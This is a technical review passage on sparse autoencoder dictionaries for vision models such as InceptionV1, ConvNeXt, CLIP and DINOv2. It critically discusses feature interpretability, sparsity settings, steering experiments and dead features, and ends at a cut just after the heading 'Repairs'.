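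Gorton ran the same test on the SAE features from mixed3b's 5×5 branch. Some features closely matched the known curve detector neurons. Others responded to orientations that no single neuron detected, and these are the "missing" curve detectors of the paper's title. Gorton shows only some of the new detectors and gives no total, so it is unclear whether the features cover all orientations.

The test is convincing because Gorton took the stimuli and plots from earlier research on neurons instead of designing them around the SAE, and because the SAE was trained on photographs without labels for curves. A feature that responded to clocks or wheels in general would have produced a different plot from one that responds to a curve at a single angle.

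The heights of the lobes are less informative than their directions. Both projects measured activation in standard deviations, and this unit favours sparse responses. Suppose a unit fires at the same strength at a fraction $p$ of positions and is silent at the rest. When it fires, its activation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above its mean. That is 3 for a unit that fires at 10% of positions and about 10 for one that fires at 1%. An SAE feature can therefore have a longer lobe than a neuron just because it fires less often.

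The plots also don't show whether the network uses the new directions. An SAE's encoder takes a weighted sum of all 96 channels in the branch, and such a sum could peak between two neurons' preferred orientations even if no later layer depended on it. The sparsity penalty makes this less likely, since the dictionary includes a direction only if it helps reconstruct many images while keeping the penalty low. But Gorton did not remove the new features and measure the effect on the next layer, which would have been a more direct test.

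### Neurons that divide into features

Many neurons outside the curve family had no clear description. For example, the Circuits project couldn't assign neuron 44 of conv2d1 to any family. This neuron contributes more than any other to feature 196, which responds fairly consistently to a gradual change in brightness across its receptive field. According to Gorton, the dictionary divides neuron 44 among several features. Each of these has a clear description: some respond to brightness gradients at other orientations, some to colour contrast, and some to stripes at a certain angle, regardless of their exact position.

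Neuron 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries between regions, with a preference for fur on one side. The dictionary has one feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur, both at the same orientation. These features are more precise than the neuron, but the neuron already had a sensible description. A dictionary with eight times as many entries as channels can also divide a coherent response into narrower ones, so this example is weaker evidence that the neuron combines unrelated things. Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations, and found that its division into separate curve features depends on the sparsity penalty.

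These cases are chosen examples. Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and writes that the results seem representative of a wider trend, but does not try to establish this systematically. The main display of interpretable features includes one per layer, five of 2,944 in total. It shows that such features exist but not how common they are, and there is no matching sample of neurons or of randomly chosen features. Both InceptionV1 studies are short workshop papers. Gorton presented one at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, and Bozoukov presented the other at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025.

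### Features spread across branches

In an appendix, Gorton used SAEs trained on all of mixed3b to test the assumption behind the single-branch dictionaries. For each feature, Gorton took the decoder direction, dropped its negative entries and measured how much of the rest lay in the 96 channels of the 5×5 branch.

No feature lay entirely in that branch. The most specialised one had about 80% of its positive weight there, while others had almost none. Gorton doesn't set a threshold for calling a feature branch-specific.

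This percentage needs a baseline because the branches differ in size. The 5×5 branch has 96 of mixed3b's 480 channels, so a feature with equal weights everywhere would have 20% of its total weight in the branch. If the percentage is the length of the feature's direction inside the branch divided by its full length, the same feature would score $\sqrt{96/480}$, or 45%. The paper mentions a norm without stating which one. 80% is well above both baselines, but a feature at 45% could be strongly specialised or completely even, depending on the norm.

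Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, which agrees with a 2021 finding by Chelsea Voss and colleagues that the curve neurons were concentrated there. The branch-only SAE was therefore a better choice for curves than for most other features in mixed3b. It was still imperfect for curves, because a feature with 80% of its weight in the branch has the other 20% in channels that the SAE never received. Gorton argues that the features in the main results are still valid and that the branch-only dictionaries simply miss others. That seems right for the curve detectors, because their responses were tested directly on artificial curves.

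In preliminary experiments, Gorton found that mixed4e, a layer in the middle of the network, showed much the same pattern as mixed3b. But in mixed5b, the last Inception module, a small fraction of features were highly concentrated in the 5×5 branch and most were spread more widely across branches.

### Animals, poses and colours in the middle layers

Bozoukov studied branches in the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, which share a 14×14 grid and have between 512 and 832 channels. Each SAE is trained on a whole layer, with an expansion factor of 16 and TopK with $k = 32$. A dictionary for mixed4b therefore has 8,192 features, and 32 of them (0.4%) are active at any position.

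The encoder and decoder share their weights, so each is the transpose of the other. Bozoukov tied them to avoid dead features, which would have made it harder to survey a whole branch. Each feature's activation before the TopK step is therefore the dot product of the vector with the direction that the feature adds back, plus a bias, as in the worked example with three directions in a plane. The drawback is that a tied encoder cannot learn separate weights that partly compensate for overlaps between directions.

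Most of Bozoukov's claims concern the 5×5 branches:

| Layer | Typical features in the 5×5 branch |
|---|---|
| mixed4a | complex geometric shapes |
| mixed4b | animals in certain poses or facing a certain way |
| mixed4c | a mixture of poses, positions and general animal features |
| mixed4d and mixed4e | features specific to certain species |

Bozoukov also looked at the 1×1 branches of mixed4a and mixed4d and reports that colour features in mixed4d lie largely in the 1×1 branch. This is plausible because a 1×1 filter can compare channels but not neighbouring positions, and detecting a colour requires less spatial information than detecting a leg.

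Some of the mixed4b and mixed4c features respond only to animals on the left or right side of the picture. This is surprising because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. The likely explanation is the zeros that the network adds around the image. Extending the earlier calculation gives a receptive field of 91 pixels at mixed3b, 171 at mixed4a and 235 at mixed4b. The last is wider than the 224-pixel image, so the zeros can influence every position in mixed4b, and a filter's response could depend on its distance from each edge. Bozoukov doesn't test this explanation, and pixels so far from the centre of a receptive field usually have little influence.

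The evidence for specialisation depends on the same uncertain percentages. Bozoukov calls one mixed4c feature specialised because about 40% of its "total norm" is in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 channels. That is more than three times what an even spread would give if the figure compares sums of weights (12.5%), but barely above it if the figure compares lengths (35%). The same doubt applies to the animal-part features of mixed4d, which score between 0.4 and 0.6. Bozoukov takes these scores to mean that the branch's neurons represent most of the animal features, but if the scores are ratios of lengths, the branch holds only 16% to 36% of each direction's squared length.

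Bozoukov traced a chain of features across three layers. Two mixed4b features, for animals facing left and animals facing right, lead to one animal feature in mixed4c. That feature leads to three in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. Each feature's largest contributions come from the 5×5 branch of its layer. Bozoukov describes the mixed4c feature once as a detector of animal faces and once as a detector of animals near the bottom of the image, which suggests that its meaning is not settled.

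The method for tracing the chain is also indirect. It finds the activation vector most closely related to a feature, sets that vector to zero, finds the vector in the next layer that changes most, and picks the feature whose direction is most similar to that vector. Setting the whole vector to zero removes every feature active at that position, up to 32 of them, so any of them may have caused the change in the next layer. Setting only one feature's activation to zero would be a cleaner test.

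Like Gorton, Bozoukov bases the descriptions on examples, giving enough "to show a general trend" but not a full classification of the features. Bozoukov does not report how many features in each branch fit its description, or how many in other branches would also fit it. The second omission matters more for a claim about specialisation. ImageNet contains many dogs and other animals, so animal features may be common in every branch of these layers.

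*Interpretable Features and Circuits in InceptionV1's mixed5b*, a 2024 blog post by Gorton, studies a layer at the far end of the network. Bozoukov credits the post with finding interpretable features behind polysemantic neurons in mixed5b and tracing a circuit to it from mixed5a. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, also cites the post and describes mixed5b's representations as higher-level and therefore cleaner than those of mixed3b. The post's title describes the work as a preliminary exploration, and neither paper repeats any measurements from it.

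### A modern convolutional network

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and convolutional networks have changed since. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, which borrows several ideas from transformers. Its blocks add their outputs to a running sum, much like a transformer's residual stream, and no ReLU acts on the channels of that sum. The channels are still a privileged basis, because ConvNeXt's spatial filters process each channel separately, so changing the filters' weights could not compensate for a rotation of the channels.

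*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, from June 2026, applies an SAE to ConvNeXt-Tiny, the smallest standard ConvNeXt. The network was pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on about 8,000 aircraft photographs, after which it classified 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Its last stage outputs a 7×7 grid with 768 channels. The paper calls the vectors at these grid positions "patch-level", although the network is convolutional and has no transformer patch tokens. The dictionary has 8,192 features, 10.7 times the number of channels, and was trained with an L1 penalty.

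The SAE explains 99.78% of the variance in the activations of test images, but a dictionary can reconstruct well by using many features at once, and the study doesn't report L0. The sparsity penalty also seems mild. The loss averages the squared error over the 768 channels and the feature activations over the 8,192 features, and multiplies the second average by 0.01. Multiplying the whole loss by 768 puts it in the form used earlier, with $\lambda = 0.01 \times 768/8192$, or about 0.0009. The study also describes no limit on the length of the decoder columns, so the SAE could have lowered the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns instead of by making the code sparser.

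The study ranks features by their average activation over their 50 strongest patches and saves the top 100 for inspection. It tests eight features that a person chose from the dictionary for being interpretable and varied. One responds mostly to the struts between the wings of biplanes, another to the windows of business jets, and another to rear landing gear. None of the eight responds to only one part. The landing-gear feature also fires on engines, and all 50 of its strongest patches come from Boeing 737s, so it may represent the lower half of a Boeing 737 as much as landing gear. Testing it on patches from other aircraft with similar landing gear could distinguish between these interpretations.

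The aircraft study goes further than the InceptionV1 papers in testing whether its features matter to the network's decisions. For the 50 strongest patches of each feature, it blurs part of the image or sets the feature's activation to zero, and measures the change in the network's raw score for the correct family. The averages over the eight features are:

| Change | Drop in the correct family's score | Predictions that changed |
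|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3×3 patches around the feature | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3×3 block | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Set the feature to zero at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |

Blurring the region where a feature fires does far more damage than blurring a random region. This shows that the regions matter, but it is weaker evidence about the features, because a random region may contain sky or runway, and blurring almost any part of the aircraft would probably do more damage than blurring those. A fairer control would blur other parts of the same aircraft.

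Setting a feature to zero tests the feature itself, and the effects are tiny. The study concludes that the network's evidence is distributed over many features and positions. That is reasonable, but the experiment's design explains part of the gap between these effects and those of blurring pixels. The network averages the 49 positions after this stage, so a change at one position is divided by 49, whereas blurring pixels alters the vectors at many positions and all the features active there. In the last two rows, removing a feature everywhere has about 14 times the effect of removing it at its strongest position, so these features must also be active over much of the rest of the grid.

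The controls for this test are also weak. Removing a randomly chosen feature had almost no effect, but most of the 8,192 features are presumably inactive in any given image, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. It would be better to compare against removing a random feature that is active in the same image. The study proposes removing groups of related features in future work, which could show whether landing gear, for example, matters to the network when several features represent it together.

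## Training dictionaries on CLIP's vision transformer

In 2024, Hugo Fry trained one of the first SAEs for CLIP on the residual stream of the Large model. Fry used the CLS token, a single vector per image instead of a grid of them, to get features about the whole image. Fry chose a late layer to get abstract features.

### A dictionary for the CLS token

The SAE uses an expansion factor of 64, which gives 65,536 features for vectors of width 1,024, and an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 8 \times 10^{-5}$. ImageNet's 1.28 million CLS vectors amount to fewer than 20 per feature. The SAE still explained 86% of the variance with an L0 of 26, although most of its features belong to a cluster that fires very rarely.

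Many of the other features respond to properties of a whole scene. Fry illustrated each one with the 16 images that activate it most. One responds to photographs that look as if they were taken around the First World War, and another to photographs that look as if they are from the 1950s. There are features for France, Turkey and Italy. The top images for France include the national football kit and a French fighter jet, and those for Italy include a photograph of a dog with a watermark ending in ".it". Other features respond to animals eating other animals, mothers with their young, taxidermy, or several identical animals in one picture. A few respond to qualities of the image itself, such as pixelation and the coloured fringes that a poor lens produces.

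Fry picked these examples because they were interesting, and the top images are limited to what ImageNet contains. Ambulances are common among the top images for the Italy feature, and bridges are common among those for a Harry Potter feature. Fry attributes both to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but the top images alone can't rule out that the Italy feature partly represents ambulances. Fry also used feature visualisation on a few features. The resulting image for a tennis feature contained rackets, balls, wristbands and the letters ATP (the men's professional tour), which makes it unlikely that the feature depends on something else the tennis photographs share.

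This selection affects the "guess the input image" test less. Fry's web app displays the features that are active on a hidden image, and the player guesses what the image shows. The hidden image determines the features, so the app can't show only the best ones in the dictionary. The test is informal, since Fry reports no success rate. One or two clear features might also be enough for a good guess, even if the other 24 were meaningless.

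Fry also tried to name features automatically by comparing their directions with CLIP's text vectors for the ImageNet labels. This "did not work at all", although Fry spent less than a day on it. It may have failed partly because the labels name objects, so none of them fits a feature for the 1950s.

### Why CLIP's loss fell

To check how much information the reconstruction loses, Fry replaced the CLS token with the SAE's reconstruction and let CLIP finish its computation. Fry paired each image with the text "A photo of a" followed by its ImageNet label, and computed CLIP's original contrastive loss over batches of these pairs. The loss was lower with the reconstruction than with the original CLS token, even though the reconstruction misses 14% of the variance. This was already true after the SAE had trained on 40,000 vectors.

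Fry favours the explanation that ImageNet is much narrower than CLIP's training data. CLIP's activations contain distinctions that matter for that wider range of images but not for classifying ImageNet photographs. An SAE trained on ImageNet learns the directions that vary most there and drops much of the rest, which would act as noise when predicting ImageNet labels.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) later found the same effect in a different CLIP model, ViT-B/32. In *Prisma*, which introduces an open-source toolkit for interpreting vision transformers, they trained CLS dictionaries for every layer. With TopK and $k = 64$, the loss fell slightly from layer 7 onwards and most at layer 11, where it went from 6.762 to 6.758. They suggest that the SAE removes noise, but call the mechanism unclear.

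CLIP classifies most ImageNet images correctly, yet these losses are only slightly below ln 1000, or 6.908, the loss from guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes. The evaluation probably left out the learned temperature, which multiplies the similarity scores before the softmax. If so, the loss is roughly 6.908 minus the average gap between the right label's cosine similarity and the mean over all labels. The SAE then widened this gap by about 3%, which doesn't show that CLIP classified more images correctly.

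Accuracy can improve too, at least with a related method. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts an MLP block's output from its input, and a cross-layer transcoder also uses features from earlier layers. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced CLIP's MLP blocks with such transcoders and found that the model kept its classification accuracy in many settings and improved in some. They trained on small datasets such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, so the gains are consistent with Fry's explanation.

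Narrow data may be only part of the explanation. In *Prisma*, SAE reconstructions also lowered the classification loss of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, by less than 1% at several middle layers. DINO's developers trained it on ImageNet itself, so its activations should not contain much that is useful only for a wider range of images. One test would be to train the SAE on images as varied as CLIP's training data and see whether the loss still falls. Fry planned to do this with LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs.

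### Layers, tokens and positions

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) extended the method from one token at one layer to every token at every layer. They used ViT-B/32 and trained each SAE on ImageNet for one epoch, with an expansion factor of 64 that gives each dictionary 49,152 features. Some of the SAEs use an L1 penalty and others use TopK.

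In the L1 dictionaries, L0 for patch tokens was between 300 and 700. It was highest near the centre of the image, and this remained true through the last layer. Joseph and colleagues take this pattern to mean that the central patches contain more information, which is plausible because photographers tend to put the subject there.

The CLS token, by contrast, had a low L0 in the early layers, about as low as in language models, and its L0 rose sharply around layers 6 and 7. This is expected because the CLS token starts out identical for every image, and a few features can still describe most of it after one or two blocks. As attention brings in more information from the patches, CLS tokens from different images become less alike, and reconstructing them takes more features.

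Joseph Bloom's SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small had an L0 of 20 to 50, so CLIP's patch tokens had 3 to 14 times as many active features as GPT-2's tokens. Joseph and colleagues suggest that vision and language models process information in fundamentally different ways.

### Whether vision needs denser codes

L0 depends partly on the L1 penalty chosen in training, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the dictionary's directions don't overlap and a vector contains features with true strengths $s_1, s_2, \ldots$. As in the worked example with three directions, the L1 penalty lowers each activation by $\lambda/2$, so only features stronger than that remain active. If the strengths fall off as $s_i = r/i$, about $2r/\lambda$ features are active. Dividing $\lambda$ by ten therefore gives ten times as many active features for the same vector. Doubling the vector's length doubles the number.

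When Joseph and colleagues lowered the L1 coefficient from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ on the first MLP block's output, L0 rose from 57 to 598, and the extra features raised the explained variance from 89% to 99%. At layer 5, the same change multiplied L0 by five.

Because L0 also depends on vector length, comparisons of L0 between tokens or models are uncertain unless training first rescales all vectors to the same length. Joseph and colleagues relate the spread of L0 in the first layer to patch tokens with large norms and a CLS token with a small norm. But length isn't the only influence, since the outlier tokens in Ro and colleagues' CLIP dictionaries were the longest and had fewer active features than average.

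An L0 of several hundred is also hard to call sparse when the vector has only 768 entries. Any 768 linearly independent directions can reproduce every such vector exactly, if their activations may be negative. Some of the *Prisma* dictionaries for patch tokens were trained with almost no sparsity penalty and have an L0 near 1,000, so their codes have more active entries than the vectors they describe. Their L0 is high because the penalty was too weak to enforce sparsity, so we can learn little about images from it.

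A fairer comparison considers L0 and reconstruction together. The dictionaries below differ in model, token and layer, so the table can only show what is possible:

| Dictionary | Activation vectors | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fry, L1 | CLS token, ViT-L, late layer | 26 | 86% |
| Ro and colleagues | patch tokens, ViT-B/16, final layer | 30 | 90% |
| Joseph and colleagues, TopK | all tokens, ViT-B/32, layer 11 | 64 | 78% |
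| Joseph and colleagues, TopK | all tokens, ViT-B/32, layer 2 | 64 | 68% |
| Joseph and colleagues, L1 | MLP output, ViT-B/32, layer 5, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ | 368 | 77% |
| Joseph and colleagues, L1 | MLP output, ViT-B/32, layer 5, $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ | 1,841 | 98% |

Both Fry and Ro et al. reconstructed CLIP activations well with L0 values in the range of the GPT-2 dictionaries, so these activations do not generally require an L0 of several hundred. Some of the L1 dictionaries for ViT-B/32 seem poorly trained. On the CLS token at layer 11, one in *Prisma* used 386 active features to explain 65% of the variance, while a TopK dictionary explained 84% with 64. Some layers may still be harder to describe sparsely, since 64 features left almost a third of the variance at layer 2 unexplained.

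In *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the gap and treat the best sparsity for vision as an open question. Images may contain more information per token than text, patches may be larger units than words, CLS and patch tokens may need different levels of sparsity, and methods developed for language models may work less well on vision models.

They support the point about patch size with a calculation. ViT-B/32 divides an image into about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 can take 1,024, roughly 20 times as many. Dividing an L0 of 500 by 20 gives 25, which is in GPT-2's range. But this compares the total number of active features in one image with the total in one full-length text, and there is no reason to expect those to be equal. GPT-2's maximum length was a design choice, and a longer maximum would make CLIP's codes seem sparser by the same calculation.

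Patch size predicts reconstruction quality better when only vision transformers are compared. Smaller patches should contain less and so be easier to reconstruct with the same number of features. Chatzoudis and colleagues found this with TopK transcoders trained on two CLIP models with $k = 128$. On ImageNet-100, the transcoders explained 90% of the variance in MLP outputs for the model with 32-pixel patches and 94.5% for the model with 16-pixel patches. Each output can use 128 features from every layer up to its own, so the codes are less sparse than $k$ suggests, but this is true of both models. Patch size may also help explain why Ro and colleagues, who used 16-pixel patches, needed so few features.

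Another approach is to build sparsity into CLIP from the start. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports that models trained to produce sparse image and text vectors remain competitive with ordinary CLIP. This shows that matching images with text doesn't require a dense final vector, though we can't infer from it how many features the patch tokens of an ordinary CLIP model need.

The evidence so far doesn't establish that vision is inherently less sparse than language. Testing that would require training SAEs of the same design and relative size on both kinds of model and comparing L0 at several levels of reconstruction quality. Even for vision transformers alone, the appropriate sparsity is unsettled; the residual replacement study swept over many values of $k$ because no standard value existed.

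### Changing CLIP's output through its features

Sparsity and reconstruction say little about whether a feature affects what CLIP does. Joseph and colleagues measured this by setting one feature to a high activation on every token and recording how CLIP's output changed. They compared each image vector with the text vectors of 5,000 concept words and turned the similarities into probabilities. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ for image $i$ before the change, and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ the probability after it, the steerability of feature $f$ is

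$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

where $I$ is the set of test images. If the original probabilities are spread thinly and the change moves all of the probability onto $n$ words equally, $S_f$ is about $1/n$. A feature counts as steerable if its score is above 0.1, which corresponds to roughly ten words or fewer.

About 11% of the features tested at layer 11 passed (1,322 of 12,000). About 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. For example, a dragon feature moved it to "dragon". The score doesn't depend on whether the words are related, so a feature that raised the probabilities of "carrot" and "organization" equally would get a high score of about 0.5. The score can also miss meaningful features. One feature raised the probability of "sand", "desert", "beach" and similar words without concentrating it on any one of them, probably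 because the vocabulary had no word for what the feature represented.

The test at layer 11 mostly measures whether a feature's direction $d_f$ alone lies close to the text vectors of a few words. Joseph and colleagues number the layers from 0, so layer 11 is the last one, after which CLIP uses only the CLS token. They set the feature's activation to 150, beyond which nothing further changed. At that strength, $d_f$ dominates the CLS token, and since the later steps largely ignore the vector's length, CLIP's output depends almost entirely on $d_f$ rather than on the image. The test is useful for naming features, but it doesn't show how much a feature matters at the strengths it reaches on real images.

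Joseph and colleagues also compared features with single coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons. Steering a quarter of the features (over 12,000) gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 concepts, while steering a quarter of the neurons (192) gave access to about 50, so the neurons reached more concepts per unit tested. Testing 12,000 random directions would have shown whether the SAE's directions are better than arbitrary ones or whether the SAE reached more concepts only because it has more directions.

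Suppressing features on real images is more informative about their normal role. Joseph and colleagues tested this on typographic attacks, in which a word written on a picture misleads CLIP about what the picture shows. They found 495 features at the last layer that were linked to written text and set them to zero. Accuracy rose from 54% to 79% on one set of attacked images and by 4 to 6 points on two others, but fell by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet images. A method designed for this kind of attack did about as well or slightly better on two of the three sets.

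The evidence from photographs of celebrities is weaker. CLIP often misclassifies the gender of people whose hair colour is unusual for their gender in the dataset. Suppressing features for blond hair raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 77.8% to 81.1%, while suppressing random features changed almost nothing. The percentages imply that this group had 180 images, so the gain is six more correct answers. It also comes from the best of many combinations of layer and SAE.

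### How the choice of token changes the features

The patch dictionary that Stevens and colleagues trained on ViT-B/16 can show which patches of an image are blue, while a CLS dictionary can show only that the image contains a blue bird. When they selected the patches on a blue jay's wing, they found a feature for blue feathers. Suppressing it changed the prediction of a bird classifier built on CLIP from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a feature for the black necklace of a Canada warbler changed the prediction to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace.

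But patch tokens also contain abstract features. In the same dictionary, one feature responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responds to crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoon collisions. These resemble Fry's country features, although they come from patches. Late patch tokens can contain such features because attention has brought in information from the rest of the image.

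Training seems to matter at least as much as the choice of token for features like these. Stevens and colleagues found no matching features in a patch dictionary of the same size for DINOv2. The DINOv2 feature that best matched their Brazilian images responded most strongly to lamps in ImageNet. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training on text, which is reasonable because captions often name countries and events that look different from one picture to the next. However, they searched by hand and chose the sparsity penalty by looking at the resulting features. A different penalty might have produced a Brazil feature for DINOv2, and the two models also differ in their training images.

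The transcoders of Chatzoudis and colleagues show another difference between patch tokens and the CLS token. For patch tokens, the output of each MLP block came mostly from features in the same layer, while for the CLS token it drew on features from many earlier layers. A dictionary trained on the CLS token at one late layer therefore describes the combined contributions of many layers, without showing which layer added each part.

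Results from DINOv2 suggest that training a separate dictionary for each special kind of token is no easier than training one on all tokens. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) compares SAEs trained on all tokens with SAEs trained only on outlier tokens or only on register tokens. The specialised SAEs had features that fired slightly more often, and their reconstructions matched the direction of the original vectors less closely, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63.

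## Setting sparsity and dictionary size, and handling dead features

The projects described so far chose very different sparsity settings and dictionary sizes. Gorton's dictionaries had at most 8 features per channel, while Fry's had 64 per coordinate of the residual stream. Large dictionaries often contain dead features, which add nothing to the reconstruction. A strong L1 penalty can also silence features permanently, while a very weak one keeps most of them firing but produces a code that is hardly sparse.

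### One L1 coefficient on two networks

The effect of an L1 coefficient depends on the scale of the activations, so the same value can be strict on one network and lenient on another. Suppose a second network's activation vectors are $s$ times as long as the first's but otherwise identical. The same dictionary of unit-length directions describes them, with every activation and bias multiplied by $s$. The loss becomes

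$$\|sx - s\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i s f_i = s^2\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\sum_i f_i\Big)$$

The factor $s^2$ in front doesn't change which code is best, so training on the second network with coefficient $\lambda$ gives the same code as training on the first with $\lambda/s$.

Take a vector of norm 1 that contains a strong feature at 0.997 and a weak one at 0.08, with directions at right angles. As before, the penalty lowers each activation by $\lambda/2$ and removes any feature weaker than that:

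| Vector norm | λ | Strong feature, true and coded | Weak feature, true and coded | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.997 and 0.897 | 0.08 and 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 9.97 and 9.87 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 9.97 and 8.97 | 0.8 and 0 | 1 |

The network with norm 10 needs a coefficient ten times as large to get the same code.

Real networks can differ by this much. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports results for SAEs trained on patch tokens from DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, and from SigLIP 2, an image-text model similar to CLIP. On ImageNet, the mean squared error was 115 for DINOv3 and 0.35 for SigLIP 2. If both SAEs missed the same fraction of the variance, DINOv3's activations would be about 18 times as large.

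So Fry's penalty of $8 \times 10^{-5}$ wasn't necessarily stricter than the one Gorton used for mixed3b, even though its value is 23 times as large. The simplest remedy is to rescale the activations before training, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* does by normalising its inputs to zero mean and unit variance.

The right $\lambda$ still depends on scale if only the penalty changes. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) adds a penalty on the ratio of the activations' L1 norm to their L2 norm. The ratio stays the same when all activations shrink together, so it avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. But the squared error still grows as $s^2$ while the ratio stays constant, so the effective coefficient is $\lambda/s^2$, which depends on scale even more than with an L1 penalty. Jacquier and colleagues searched for a separate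 $\lambda$ for each combination of model, dataset and $k$.

### Choosing k and the number of features

With TopK, multiplying every vector and bias by $s$ leaves the ranking of the features unchanged, so the same $k$ features stay active. The researcher still has to choose $k$ and the number of features $m$. The residual replacement study tried many combinations and fitted the reconstruction loss with a formula that Gao and colleagues had used for language models:

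$$L(m,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_m \log m + \delta \log k \log m} + e^{\zeta + \eta \log k}$$

The second term doesn't contain $m$, so it is the error that remains at a given $k$ however large the dictionary becomes. If that error is too high, $k$ has to rise. The formula explained at least 99% of the variation in loss at every layer of the three transformers studied. The researchers picked settings that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Deeper layers generally needed a larger $k$ or more features to reach this level, except the last two, which needed fewer.

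A reconstruction target gives a lower limit on $k$ but doesn't show whether the features are interpretable. Jacquier and colleagues trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on image embeddings from CLIP's Large model. They scored each feature by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, with higher scores for more similar images. On ImageNet, the averages over three training runs were:

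| k | Variance explained | Mean similarity score | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 77.5% | 0.498 | 22 |
| 64 | 82.4% | 0.464 | 4 |
| 128 | 87.3% | 0.424 | 2 |

A larger $k$ improved reconstruction and left fewer dead features, but the images activating each feature became less alike. On a supervised vision transformer, the score fell from 0.346 to 0.155 over the same range, while explained variance rose by only six points. The best $k$ therefore depends on whether accurate reconstruction or focused features matter more for the task.

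Changing $k$ after training is also risky. Jacquier and colleagues found that an ordinary TopK SAE reconstructs worse when it keeps more features than it did in training. This is probably because TopK sets the activations below the cut-off to zero, so reconstruction training never adjusts them to useful values. Both penalties that Jacquier and colleagues tested, including the ratio penalty, kept the error almost flat when $k$ was raised above its training value.

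There is less evidence on dictionary size. Fry retrained the CLS dictionary with an expansion factor of 16 instead of 64 and got very similar results, which suggests that most of the larger dictionary was unnecessary for ImageNet.

### How features die

Before the ReLU, feature $i$ has the value $z_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i$, where $w_i$ is its row of the encoder and $b_i$ its encoder bias. If $z_i$ is negative for every training vector, the ReLU always outputs zero, and small changes to $w_i$ or $b_i$ don't affect the loss, so their gradients are zero. The gradient of the decoder column $d_i$ is also zero because it is proportional to the feature's activation. The feature's own parameters therefore stop changing, and the feature can recover only if training moves $b_{\text{dec}}$, which all features share, far enough to make $z_i$ positive for some vector.

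An L1 penalty can cause a feature to die. It lowers the activation whenever the feature fires, so a feature that contributes little to the reconstruction may end up with a negative $z_i$ everywhere. By the scaling argument above, the same $\lambda$ does this more readily in a network with small activations. With TopK, a feature can also die because its $z_i$, even when positive, is never among the $k$ largest.

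Many features are dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain this with the mean activation vector $\mu$. At the start of training the biases are zero, so

$$z_i = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second depends on the image. Suppose one coordinate is always near 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a feature has a weight of −0.01 on the large coordinate, that coordinate contributes about −10 on every input, and the others will rarely, if ever, offset it. A feature with a weight of +0.01 gets about +10 instead and fires on almost every input.

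Simon and colleagues measure the problem with $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each coordinate. If the variable term is roughly Gaussian, the chance that the ReLU silences a feature on all of $N$ test vectors is

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 vectors. The formula gives almost no dead features at $\gamma = 1$, 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$, approaching 50% as $\gamma$ grows. TopK leaves many more features dead because it selects the features most aligned with the mean on every input. With 64 active features out of 8,192, the corresponding formula gives 94% dead features at $\gamma = 5$.

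Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. Simon and colleagues also trained SAEs on a middle layer of each model. For every language model, they could train an SAE without dead features, but for many protein and vision models even the best setting left most of the dictionary dead. The number of dead features therefore depends on the activations as well as on the SAE's settings.

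### Repairs

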